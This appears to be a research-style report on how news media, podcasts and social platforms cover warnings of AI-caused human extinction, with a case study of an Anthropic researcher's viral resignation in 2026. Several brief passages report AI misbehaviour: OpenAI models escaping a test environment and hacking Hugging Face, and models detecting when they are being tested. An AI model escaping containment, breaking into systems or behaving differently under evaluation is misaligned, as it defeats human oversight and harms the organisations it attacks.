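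This produced 1,943 conclusions, 209 of them about existential risk. The models classified 106 of those as pessimistic, 87 as optimistic and 16 as neutral. A simple search for episodes about extinction would therefore include many guests who thought the danger was exaggerated.

Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different guest, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified 82 percent of the pairs as contradictory, compared with 37 percent in the debate about jobs. The researchers then looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two sides settled all the others.

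| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgment | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions made up the rest. Guests talked about facts more than anything else, but they disagreed mostly about what AI will be able to do and what would happen as a result. For example, Yann LeCun argued that AI will improve gradually and that people will develop countermeasures as it does, as they have with earlier technologies. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and said that an existential disaster leaves no second chance. Both considered extinction unacceptable. They appeared in separate episodes, so the comparison does not show how either would have answered the other.

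The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 guests, was that a superintelligence would pursue goals that had no place for humans. Ten optimists argued that nobody has a credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Others argued that because people design AI, it lacks the drives that evolution gave animals.

Values may play a larger role in these disagreements than the table shows. Guests left 42.5 percent of their value judgments unstated, and any that the models failed to infer could not be counted as disagreements. However, Koçak and colleagues point out that a separate project, which brought opposing experts together for months, also found that they differed mainly over causes and forecasts. This is fairly strong evidence that values play a small role, because those experts had time to state theirs.

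Two doctoral students checked the arguments that models had extracted from 30 guest summaries. In the first round, at least one student had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments, and they found other arguments that the models had missed. After changes to the system, both students accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation in a second round. But they used the same 30 summaries both times, and they compared the arguments with the summaries rather than the original conversations, so the check would not have revealed whether a model had softened a guest's warning while summarizing it.

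The results describe Fridman's guests, not podcasting as a whole. Koçak and colleagues chose the show partly because its guests hold varied views and have two or three hours to explain them. A host who invited only AI safety researchers would get a more pessimistic mix, and a comedian's show might discuss the subject only briefly. Koçak and colleagues studied 491 episodes spread over eight years, less than 0.05 percent of the number that Litterer and colleagues collected from two months of 2020.

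### Episodes published and minutes heard

Counts of clips or episodes measure how much is published, not how many people watch or listen. A warning on cable news at four in the morning adds as much to GDELT's percentage as one in prime time, and a podcast episode with 200 listeners counts the same as one with two million.

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to measure the audience of YouTube channels about AI risk. Their basic unit was the viewer minute:

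viewer minutes = views × length of the video × share of the video watched

Where creators did not supply their own data, the pair assumed that the average viewer watched 33 percent of a video. They therefore estimated that Robert Miles, the maker of AI safety videos best known to the people they asked, had drawn about 31.6 million viewer minutes over roughly ten years. A television program with a million viewers would reach that total in 32 minutes, although people who seek out an explanation of AI risk probably pay closer attention.

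These estimates depend heavily on how much of each video people watch. A video maker whose own work was in the ranking objected that viewers watched only 12 percent of his most popular podcasts on average. For a two-hour interview with 100,000 views, 33 percent gives about 4 million viewer minutes and 12 percent gives 1.4 million. He also noted that some channels pay to promote their videos. The 17 million views listed for the Future of Life Institute's podcast were for the nonprofit's whole channel, and about 12 million of them came from three videos on autonomous weapons and nuclear war. By his count, the podcast had about 1 million.

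Figures for large interview shows have a similar problem. *The Diary of a CEO*, a British podcast whose interviews run an hour or more, had 12.1 million YouTube subscribers and 850 million views by July 2025, but those totals cover every subject and exclude people who listen in audio apps. Comparable figures for Coxon's interviews do not seem to be available.

Counting episodes and counting minutes listened can give opposite results. In a hypothetical month, 100 small podcasts each interview someone who warns of extinction, and one popular podcast interviews someone who dismisses the idea. Almost all the episodes feature a warning, but if the popular podcast's audience is large enough, people spend more time listening to the dismissal.

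| | Episodes | Listeners per episode | Minutes heard per listener | Total minutes heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest warns of extinction | 100 | 2,000 | 30 | 6 million |
| Guest dismisses the idea | 1 | 3 million | 40 | 120 million |

Warnings make up 99 percent of the episodes but less than 5 percent of the minutes heard. If the popular show had invited the person who issued the warning, warnings would have made up almost all the minutes heard, while the number of episodes would barely have changed.

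Even the number of minutes heard does not show who heard the claim itself. A viewer who watches the first 12 percent of a three-hour interview stops after about 22 minutes. If the guest first mentions extinction in the second hour, that viewer does not hear the claim, although it appears in the transcript and the view is counted in the total.

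## Who makes the claims in the news

Researchers can study who makes catastrophe claims in the news by counting who is mentioned, who is quoted, or who first made each claim, and the answer depends on which they count. A story about Coxon's resignation, for example, can name a dozen people and companies, quote three of them, and repeat a warning that someone else made first. Nobody seems to have published any of these counts for catastrophe claims across the whole period since 2014. Researchers have counted the people and companies in AI news more generally, but the rest of the history has to come from prominent cases.

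### Mentions, quotations and origins

Mentions are the easiest to count because software can find names in text. They show whom journalists associate with a subject, but a person can be mentioned without saying anything or agreeing with anyone. An article in which LeCun dismisses Hinton's warning adds one mention for each of them.

Quotations show who got to speak, but they are hard to count because researchers have to match each statement to its speaker. A program that Zai and colleagues tried found about ten times as many politicians speaking as their human coders did. Researchers also need to record what each speaker said, because an article may quote LeCun and Hinton once each, and only Hinton's quotation would be a catastrophe claim.

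To find an origin, a researcher has to work out who first made the claim or whose action prompted the story. This comes closest to measuring influence over the news, but the answer is often debatable. Coxon's best-known sentence attributed a belief to the people building AI. He told Time that anyone could find the same fears in "the public statements of the CEOs", as Gizmodo reported, and the newsletter Obsolete observed that his warning was not news to AI insiders. Coxon set off the coverage in September 2026, but the claim goes back to company heads and, before them, to writers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He also gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted on X, so the coverage did not begin with the post alone.

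### Mentions in "Killer Robots" articles

CSET's study of American news from 2012 to 2020 has the most detailed count of mentions. Imbrie and colleagues found that articles with the Killer Robots frame, which is mainly about autonomous weapons, mentioned Musk more than any other person. Donald Trump was mentioned most in the articles about competition and in those about the end of work. Across all four frames, political leaders and technology executives were mentioned more often than prominent academics, authors and computer scientists.

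The team also sorted the organizations that the articles mentioned. The table compares the Killer Robots articles with those that presented AI as an economic gold rush.

| Type of organization | Killer Robots | Economic Gold Rush |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 31.5% | 40.7% |
| US government | 25.0% | 7.0% |
| Media | 12.9% | 12.1% |
| Universities | 9.7% | 3.5% |
| Other companies | 8.6% | 28.9% |
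| Nongovernmental organizations | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Intergovernmental organizations | 3.9% | 2.5% |

These are shares of all mentions of organizations. Elsewhere in the paper, Imbrie and colleagues round the same figures and describe them as shares of articles, saying, for example, that AI companies appear in 32 percent of Killer Robots articles. The first description is probably correct, because the full columns add up to nearly 100 percent.

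Universities had a larger share of mentions in Killer Robots articles than in any of the other three frames, so academics were relatively prominent when the subject was danger. AI companies still received more than three times as many mentions as universities, but they were not necessarily the ones giving the warnings. Google was the most mentioned organization, and in 2018 thousands of its employees protested against its work on a Pentagon program that analyzed drone footage. An article about that protest would have added a mention of Google even if nobody from its management had spoken to the reporter.

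### Industry sources

Studies of quotations and story origins have found that companies supply much of the news about AI. J. Scott Brennen led a study of British coverage in 2018 at the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford. Nielsen, the institute's then director, wrote in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that nearly 60 percent of the articles were based on an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry also supplied 33 percent of the unique sources, almost twice as many as universities did.

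If "unique" means that the team counted each person once across the whole sample, a chief executive who appeared in fifty articles had the same weight as a professor who appeared in one, and the industry's share of all quotations could have been higher than a third.

Canadian researchers similarly found that newspapers there treated AI more as business news than as science, and that very few critics appeared in established media. Nielsen also cites a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was largely positive about AI and emphasized economics.

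Most of this research predates ChatGPT, and it covers all kinds of AI news. In 2018 most company spokespeople were presumably talking about their products, so the industry's share of catastrophe claims may have been much smaller than its share of all sources in AI news. Since 2023, when company heads began signing warnings, the difference may have shrunk or even reversed.

An article's tone seems to vary with its sources. In *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), Vicsek and colleagues found that American newspaper articles were more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own AI tools. One explanation is that independent experts add criticism that companies leave out. Another is that short articles about product launches tend to quote only the company and would be cheerful anyway. The finding concerns tools, and it would be a mistake to extend it to catastrophe claims. An article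 that quoted only Coxon and Hubinger, who had both worked on Anthropic's models, would be extremely negative.

### A few prolific reporters

Journalists choose whose claims to report, and a small number of them write a large part of the coverage. Nguyen and Hekman collected 3,098 articles from the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo, written by 1,098 people, an average of fewer than three articles each. Cade Metz wrote close to 200 of the articles, about 6 percent, first at Wired and then at the New York Times. Tom Simonite at Wired and George Dvorsky at Gizmodo were also unusually productive. The Guardian spread the work more evenly, and only a few of its writers wrote more than 20 articles.

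Several reporters wrote for more than one of the American outlets, but few wrote for both the Guardian and an American one. Increased coverage in two American publications may therefore partly reflect one reporter's contacts and judgment, and so may not be independent evidence of growing interest. If a reporter moves from a magazine to a daily newspaper, the newspaper's coverage of a subject can also rise without any wider change in journalism.

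These figures cover all articles about AI, and nobody has worked out how many of them contained catastrophe claims. Metz later broke the news that Hinton had left Google, so one specialist's contacts can greatly affect coverage on a particular day. Specialization could also reduce coverage, because a reporter who has heard the same warning for ten years may no longer consider it news.

### From celebrities to laboratory staff

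The best-known speakers have changed considerably since 2014. Apart from CSET's count of mentions of Musk, this account is based on prominent cases, and the sequence might look less orderly in a systematic count.

The early warnings came largely from people who were famous for work outside AI. Hawking was a physicist, and Musk was known for electric cars and rockets. Journalists could quote them on AI without explaining who they were. Because Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and later started xAI, researchers have to classify him by the position he held at the time of each statement.

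Senior AI scientists became more prominent in the news in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, signed the pause letter in March, and Hinton left Google in May. The two had shared the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, with LeCun for research on the neural networks behind modern AI. Newspapers could now present the warning as coming from the technology's inventors, although LeCun rejected it.

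Company heads joined them at the end of that month, when Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement along with Hinton and Bengio. The people warning of extinction now included people raising money to build more powerful systems, which made the accusation of self-promotion much stronger.

From 2024 onward, departing employees drew attention, first Leike, then Sharma and Coxon. Employees who stayed also spoke out. Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet. Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and become safe, warned that "most people could die" when he announced that he was joining the safety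 team of OpenAI's nonprofit.

News stories quoted the newer speakers alongside the older ones. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) includes a warning from Christiano and one from Hinton, who told the BBC that a 10 percent risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". Both were responding to the attention Coxon had drawn. A count of quotations would include all three men, though Coxon was probably the only one who prompted the coverage.

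Employees can describe things that outsiders can't see, but much of what they say is still prediction. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that AI models now detect when someone is testing them, which he had experienced directly and called "just a daily fact" of working with them. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that companies might cut corners under pressure to race. His warning about the end of the decade is a forecast, and his four months at Anthropic gave him less of an advantage in making it. Researchers who code a speaker only as an "insider" would not record which claims are observations and which are forecasts.

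### The charge of promotion

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction work as advertising. Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who studies how journalists cover technology, calls this "AI Panic Marketing" and gives Altman as the example. She uses "Panic-as-a-Business" for people such as Yudkowsky and the technology critic Tristan Harris, who in her view have made a career of the warnings.

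In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, makes the commercial argument in more detail. AI is extremely expensive to develop and its business model is unproven, so companies need investors to believe they are building something extraordinarily powerful. Saying that the technology could end civilization makes it sound that powerful, and buyers may reason that it can therefore handle office email. Serazio points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering stock market listings when Coxon's warning spread.

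Serazio writes that a warning can be alarmist and advertising at once, but he does not argue that the danger is false. He describes Coxon's and Amodei's warnings as part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". Allowing for unintentional promotion makes his argument more reasonable but harder to test, because evidence that a speaker is sincere does not count against it. Evidence about the effect of the warnings would test it, for example whether investors value a company more highly after its staff talk about extinction.

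Serazio's own research on advertising does not fit the theory well. He found themes such as empowerment and efficiency in more than seventy television commercials for AI, and he argues that companies have to make an unpopular technology seem acceptable in ordinary life. Frightening the public looks like a poor way to do that. The warnings could still impress investors while the commercials reassure customers, but both groups read the same newspapers, and fear can also bring regulation. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan also seems unlikely to work as advertising for either audience.

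### The charge of a funded network

In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt traces much of the extinction debate to two overlapping movements. Rationalists, who gathered around online forums such as LessWrong, try to improve how people reason and plan. Effective altruists try to direct charitable money where it will do the most good, and some of them conclude that even a small chance of human extinction justifies spending a great deal of money to reduce that risk.

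According to Weiss-Blatt, three donors made possible hundreds of organizations concerned with existential risk from AI: the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, and the former cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. She also notes that the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, received more than half a billion dollars from a cryptocurrency donation in 2021. She objects that reporters quote people from these organizations without naming the movements or donors behind them. She wants reporters to ask who is giving the warning, which ideas shaped it and who pays for the speaker's work, but says they need not denounce every claim.

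Politicians have used stronger language. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Fortune (2025) examined this charge and effective altruists' replies to it.

Some organizations openly pay for publicity about AI risk. When the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) hired John Sherman to direct its public engagement, it promised emotional video advertisements, collaborations with influencers, new podcasts and "targeted print and media placements". The Future of Life Institute funded 30 projects for AI safety content after starting a digital media program in 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper also reports that videos funded this way don't always discuss the direst forecasts, and that some of the creators mostly post about other subjects. A list of grants would therefore be a poor measure of how many catastrophe claims are made.

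Donor money does not explain all of the coverage, since frightening stories can attract more readers, which gives editors their own reason to print them. Weiss-Blatt quotes a Guardian writer, Steve Rose, who said in 2023 that an article on worst-case AI scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios.

The industry's supporters also pay for publicity. Tom's Hardware reported on Acutus, a little-known news site that sent an interview request under the name of a reporter whom the recipient could not trace. An investigation indirectly linked the site to Leading The Future, a $125 million political spending group backed by the AI industry. A public relations executive had shared the site's articles, and his firm's clients included a consultancy whose chief executive co-founded the group. This does not establish who paid for the site, but researchers who investigate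 the funding of people who warn about AI should also investigate the funding of those who reassure the public.

### The report about Coxon's publicity

In late September 2026, Pirate Wires, an online publication about technology and politics, extended the funding charge to Coxon himself. It said on X that a public relations firm, DEY., which represents many prominent figures in AI safety, had been booking his interviews. It cited unnamed sources and said that Coxon had earlier denied working with any outside organization. One source also claimed that the firm had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. A Free Republic forum user reposted the Pirate Wires statement the next day (SmokingJoe, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*).

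A forum copy of a publication's own promotional post is weak evidence. It includes no documents, named witnesses or response from Coxon or the firm. The report remains unconfirmed until there is a first-hand source, such as a contract, a booking email or a statement from someone involved.

It would also matter whether Coxon hired the firm before or after his post went viral. Hundreds of journalists may want to interview someone whose post has just gone viral, and hiring help to answer them is different from planning the post with a firm. The claim about Soares is more serious because, if true, it means the firm knew what was coming. The Wall Street Journal exclusive shows only that Coxon had thought about publicity, which he could have done alone. Even proof that the whole campaign was planned would not show whether Coxon believed what he wrote or whether he was right.

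### Replies to the charges

One reply is that some of the speakers gave up jobs or money. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months, and employees kept no shares unless they stayed for six. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. But he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, which could rise if talk of powerful AI lifted the whole industry or fall if it led to strict limits. He could also benefit from fame, and Gizmodo remarked that he would have far more career choices than a week earlier.

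The size of the sacrifice varies widely. Mills points out that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably already received their shares. Hinton was 75 when he left Google. Company heads such as Altman and Amodei have kept their positions, so a defense based on sacrifice does not apply to them.

Another reply is that academics with no AI product to sell give the same warning. Bengio has spent his career mainly at a university, and Hinton has repeated his view since leaving the industry. Their agreement makes it hard to explain catastrophe claims as only marketing. It is weaker evidence against the idea of a network, because academics may also take grants from the donors Weiss-Blatt names or rely on the same few arguments.

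Weiss-Blatt quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and wrote in 2024 that ideas from the forum had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. He gives the example of Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and an early LessWrong contributor. This evidence supports her case because people who took an idea from the same forum do not independently confirm it. It also complicates the charge that executives voice these fears as promotion. If executives adopted the fears before they had anything to sell, they may simply believe them.

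The most general reply is that a speaker's motive does not settle whether a claim is true. An effective altruist reply to Sacks's charge, quoted in Fortune, was that "some wealthy people" agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it."

Motive matters when readers have to take a claim on trust. They can check a smoke alarm company's figures against fire department records, but a 10 percent chance of extinction is largely one person's judgment, so it is reasonable to ask what that person stands to gain. The same applies to near-zero estimates from people who invest in AI or work for companies that build it.

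### What source counts could test

Researchers could test several parts of these arguments by sampling catastrophe claims and recording each speaker's employer, shareholdings and funding on the day of the statement. Some people would need more than one label. Tallinn, for example, has invested in Anthropic and is also among the donors Weiss-Blatt names, so either charge could apply to him.

A group's share of catastrophe claims means little unless it is compared with the group's share of all the people quoted in AI news. Suppose AI company staff made 40 percent of the catastrophe claims in a sample. That would be twice the expected share if they were 20 percent of the people quoted, but slightly less than expected if they were 45 percent. The 33 percent figure from Brennen's study is too old and too specific to Britain to serve as the baseline for American news in 2026.

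The dates of warnings would help to test the charge that they are a form of marketing. If the charge is right, company staff should give more warnings before funding rounds, product launches and stock market listings than at other times, and academics should not follow the same pattern. The comparison with academics matters because a powerful new model could prompt sincere warnings in the week of its launch. Researchers could also follow individuals through their careers, since a person who gave the same warning before, during and after working at a company probably did not adopt it to raise the share price.

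Weiss-Blatt's complaint about missing context is the easiest to check. She reports little in-depth coverage of the two movements but gives no count. Coders could find every story that quotes someone from an organization funded by the donors she names and record whether the reporter mentions the funding. They would need to do the same for stories that quote people with industry funding, since reporters may omit it just as often.

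## Which events cause surges in coverage and how long they last

Most warnings about AI catastrophe receive a little coverage, but a few set off a surge, a short period in which coverage rises well above its earlier level. Nobody appears to have published daily counts of catastrophe stories around the best-known warnings, so their surges can't yet be ranked by size. But research on other kinds of news shows how to measure a surge and how long one usually lasts.

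### Measuring a surge

A researcher first estimates a baseline, the number of stories a day that the outlets would probably have published without the event. The simplest estimate is the average for the preceding weeks. Subtracting the baseline from each later day's count gives the excess. Three numbers then describe the surge:

- **Peak** = highest daily count
- **Total excess** = sum of the daily counts above the baseline
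- **Half-life** = time the excess takes to fall by half

Suppose a group of newspapers normally publishes 20 catastrophe stories a day. After a warning the count jumps to 200, and five days later it is 110. The excess has fallen from 180 to 90, so the half-life is five days. If the excess keeps halving every five days, a pattern called exponential decay, the total is:

total excess = peak excess × half-life ÷ ln 2 = 180 × 5 ÷ 0.693 ≈ 1,300 stories

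This formula treats coverage as a smooth curve. Adding up whole days, starting with 180, gives about 1,390.

The baseline affects every later step. If the preceding weeks had been unusually busy and the researcher had used a baseline of 40, the excess would have fallen from 160 to 70 in five days. The same stories would then give a half-life of 4.2 days and a total excess of about 970, a quarter less.

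Daily coverage also varies more for some subjects than for others. *Terrorist attacks sharpen the binary perception of "Us" vs. "Them"* (2022), a study of Wikipedia page views, allows for this by subtracting the earlier average from the average for the week after an attack, then dividing by the standard deviation of the earlier daily figures, a measure of how much they normally vary. In the newspaper example, the average excess in the first week is about 123 stories a day. If the standard deviation had been 10 stories, that would be a rise of about 12 standard deviations.

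"Half-life" can also mean the time until half of the articles about an event have appeared, which is how researchers who study news events define it, according to *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (2023). The two definitions give the same answer if coverage decays exponentially from the first day. They can differ greatly for a court case, where most of the articles may appear around the verdict, weeks after the first report.

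### How long large surges last

*When it Rains, it Pours* (Litterer, Jurgens and Card, 2023) measured large surges in coverage, called media storms, in 4.2 million online articles from 815 American outlets, dated April 2020 to December 2021. Software grouped articles about the same story by comparing their text. A story counted as a storm if its coverage lasted at least a week and at least five outlets each devoted 3 percent or more of their articles to it over a three-day period.

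Only 98 stories qualified. They lasted 15 days on average, with a median of 11. Coverage most often peaked on the first day, and on average it declined steadily until about day 10 and then much more slowly. Thirteen stories peaked on day 15 or later, and eight of those led up to an event that journalists could anticipate, such as a verdict or an election. The definition excludes anything shorter than a week, so the 15-day average applies to very large stories, and most news disappears sooner.

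Public attention seems to follow a similar course. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) found that Wikipedia views of pages about events fell exponentially for 10 or 11 days after the peak and more slowly after that. *Dynamics of Media Attention* (2014) also found that a simple exponential curve fitted media data poorly. In the newspaper example, exponential decay would put a quarter of the excess, about 325 of the 1,300 stories, after day 10. A slower decline would leave more stories in that period, so a real surge with the same first week may total more than 1,300.

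Attention on social media fades faster than news coverage. *Hurricanes and hashtags* (2020) found that use of most hurricane hashtags on Twitter halved within a day or two. Newspapers can therefore still be writing about a post when people on the platform where it appeared have mostly stopped discussing it.

### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

The first famous warnings of the period came from Hawking and Musk. In May 2014, Hawking and three other scientists used the release of the film *Transcendence* to argue in the Independent that dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake. Musk compared AI to nuclear weapons that summer, and Hawking warned about AI again in a BBC interview in December.

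No published count measures coverage of these statements separately. Nerlich found that Musk's name appeared more often in British articles about AI and existential risk from 2015 onward, but that search could have missed a surge in 2014, because neither man's best-known sentence contained the phrase "existential risk". CSET's 2015 peak can't be used instead, because it mainly reflects the debate over autonomous weapons.

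Newspapers kept using the quotations well after any initial surge. In August 2015, eight months after Hawking's interview, the Sunday Times repeated his sentence about the end of the human race in an article about the weapons letter. That December, the Financial Times quoted Musk's remark from the previous year. Counting only the weeks after each statement would miss this reuse, but counting every later quotation would attribute to a 2014 interview attention that a new event had created.

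### Three warnings in the spring of 2023

The pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement all came within about ten weeks, so their effects are hard to separate. Alarm was also already growing before the pause letter. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a more capable successor to the first ChatGPT model, on March 14. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, name Ezra Klein's New York Times column of March 12 among the writing that told readers many AI experts saw an existential risk. A baseline from early March would therefore include some of this alarm.

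Hinton's warning set off another round of coverage on May 1. If the excess coverage had halved every five days, as in the invented example, only about 2 percent of its peak would have remained when the extinction statement appeared 29 days later, though a long tail would have left more. January and February 2023 are probably the safest baseline for all three events, since ChatGPT had already raised the amount of AI news by then.

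Nerlich ran the Nexis search on June 8, nine days after the extinction statement, but its total of more than 2,000 articles covers 18 years, so it doesn't show when coverage of the statement peaked or how long it took to fall by half. On the day of the search, many newspapers were reporting a remark by an adviser to British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that AI could be powerful enough to kill many people within two years. The extinction statement may have made editors more willing to print that remark. If so, some coverage of the remark should count as part of the surge that followed the statement.

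Existential warnings did not dominate the AI debate everywhere. Bruinsma and colleagues collected Swedish opinion articles published between 2000 and October 2023 and found 74 that were really about AI. Three academics coded each article's main argument as concerning a concrete short-term risk, a hypothetical or existential risk, or no risk. From 2022 onward, the emphasis shifted toward short-term risks, even though Max Tegmark, the Swedish physicist who initiated the pause letter, was a familiar expert in the national media. The sample is small, and opinion articles may respond differently from news reports.

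### Resignations, a book and a staff letter

The departures of Leike and Sutskever from OpenAI in May 2024 received considerable attention, but Lichtenberg argues that much of the public saw them as part of an internal company dispute that began when the board fired Altman. Leike's complaint that safety had lost out to "shiny products" fitted that view. A count of catastrophe claims might therefore show a smaller surge than a count of all stories about the resignations.

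In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, and in October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely. Shen's Wall Street Journal figures are annual, so they can't show whether either event increased coverage. Book coverage is also harder to measure because reviews and interviews begin before publication, so the baseline has to come from an earlier period.

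Sharma's resignation in February 2026 and the July staff letter on pacing AI development have no published story counts either. The letter's signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. It followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment.

Lichtenberg calls Coxon's resignation at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety from the leading companies since 2023. The list omits the extinction statement, which the heads of three of those companies signed. Including it makes the contrast with 2026 harder to explain, since a warning from chief executives carried far more authority than one from an unknown researcher.

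### The Coxon episode

Coxon, who was 27, announced his resignation on X on September 8, 2026. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, it was his first post there. He accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that his warning was not a marketing stunt.

The Wall Street Journal had agreed to an exclusive with Coxon beforehand. Interconnects, another newsletter about AI, points out that Joe Rogan's podcast released an episode the same day with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasting rapid AI progress. By the next morning in Europe, Stanciuc had reported the resignation and Hubinger's reply that Coxon was right. Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed the account, and Benton called it "broadly accurate".

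Broadcasters covered the story within a day. PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), a segment of just over seven minutes, aired on September 9 and featured a Wall Street Journal reporter. That evening Mills published an interview with Coxon and reported that the post had more than 115 million views. Politicians from both American parties responded within about two days.

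On September 13, five days after the post, Coxon appeared on Laura Kuenssberg's Sunday program on the BBC. The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026) reports his warning that, unless AI development slowed soon, there was "a strong chance" of it ending humanity in the near term. The next day, Fox News published its column about the "tidal wave" of coverage. The column quoted Coxon suggesting that AI might use hacking, persuasion or biological weapons, and describing a million drones suddenly activating around the world.

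By the second week, journalists were also examining the coverage itself. The public radio program On the Media aired *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026) on September 19. Three days later, in the Irish Times column *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Linehan (2026) complained that media coverage gave readers too few answers.

These dates show that new items about the story were still appearing two weeks after the post, which is about how long the average storm measured by Litterer and colleagues lasted. They are not enough to calculate the half-life of the coverage, because a column on day 14 could be one of hundreds or one of a few. The story probably met the definition of a media storm, but confirming that would require counting the articles. To qualify, an outlet that publishes 100 articles a day would have had to run at least nine about Coxon in three days, and four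 other outlets would have had to give the story a similar share of their coverage.

### Comparing views of the posts

The clearest numbers in the episode are the view counts of the resignation posts, which Lichtenberg and others collected at different times.

| Post | Date | Reported views | Time of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, leaving OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million | Not given |
| Sharma, leaving Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million | After 48 hours |
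| Coxon, leaving Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 115 million | The next evening |

The fairest comparison is between Sharma's and Coxon's posts, because both view counts date from the first two days. Coxon's post had more than 100 times as many views as Sharma's. The Algorithmic Bridge later reported that Coxon's post had 140 million views and more than 700,000 likes.

X counts a view when it shows the post on a screen, whether or not anyone reads it, and one person can account for several views. Lichtenberg at one point treats the total as "over 100 million accounts", which overstates how many people saw the post. X can also change which posts it recommends, so the same post might spread differently in 2024 and 2026. Still, none of these problems seems large enough to explain a hundredfold difference.

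The view counts don't measure how much more news coverage Coxon received. A newspaper has limited staff and space, so its output can't grow a hundredfold as easily as views can. Journalists may also cover a post because it has gone viral, or help it go viral by covering it. And the comparison leaves out Hinton, whose departure became news through an article in the New York Times.

### Why Coxon's warning spread so far

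Research on other subjects suggests looking for a combination of causes. UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?* describes a book in which Boydstun and three co-authors identify three factors behind a storm: a newsworthy event, a political climate in which it resonates, and free space in the news along with attention from outside journalism. They compared events that became storms with similar events that did not, but they rated the factors after they knew the outcome, which makes it easier to find a cause for every storm.

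Axios reported that Hubinger's reply made the warning "vastly more explosive". Critics can dismiss one departing employee as disgruntled, but that is harder when a senior colleague who is staying agrees. The July letter, which more than 1,100 people signed, shows that support from inside the companies is not enough to cause a surge. However, its request for tools to pace development was much milder than Hubinger's statement that AI could kill all humans. Hubinger may also have replied because the post was already spreading, and hourly view counts from before and after the reply would help to settle this.

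**Anger about data centers.** Lichtenberg argues that Coxon reached a public that already resented the industry. Several polling and tracking groups found that opposition to data centers, the large buildings that house AI computers, became the majority view among Americans in February and March 2026. By September, 64 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building them quickly was good, and 77 percent worried about electricity prices. This could explain why Coxon's post did better than Sharma's, which came just as opinion was turning. It does not explain why the July letter had less impact, and there is no direct evidence that people angry about power bills shared the post. Researchers could look for such evidence by comparing attention to the post in places with and without local disputes over data centers.

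**Recent security incidents.** Interconnects compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and says the ground had dried out by September. It points to the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's models, and to a breakthrough by OpenAI on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Coxon also cited the incidents, telling Mills that they had made the danger evident and Fox that there was "hard proof" that nobody knew how to control these systems. This seems a strong explanation for the difference between February and September, because a break-in makes a loss of control easier to imagine. But OpenAI's models had already escaped before the July letter, so it can't explain all of the difference between July and September.

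The Wall Street Journal's exclusive gave other newsrooms a reported story to follow, and PBS, for example, interviewed its reporter. Hinton's departure, though, also began with an exclusive in a major newspaper. Interconnects calls the launch "opportunistic media coordination" and suspects that Coxon asked AI safety groups to share the post, but it offers no direct evidence and doubts that anyone expected the post to spread so far. An initial push of this kind could matter a great deal for a first-time poster with little audience of his own.

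**Self-reinforcing attention.** In Kuran and Sunstein's availability cascade, people keep hearing a belief, find it more plausible as a result, and repeat it themselves, so it can gain support without new evidence. Lichtenberg also describes the related information cascade, in which people set aside their own judgment because so many others appear to have reached a conclusion.

Newsrooms can behave in a similar way. Suppose an editor considers the extinction warning old news but runs it after seeing five competitors lead with it, so that the next editor sees six outlets covering it. Litterer and colleagues describe two mechanisms behind media storms: outlets copy one another, and an outlet that has covered an event heavily becomes more willing to publish more about it.

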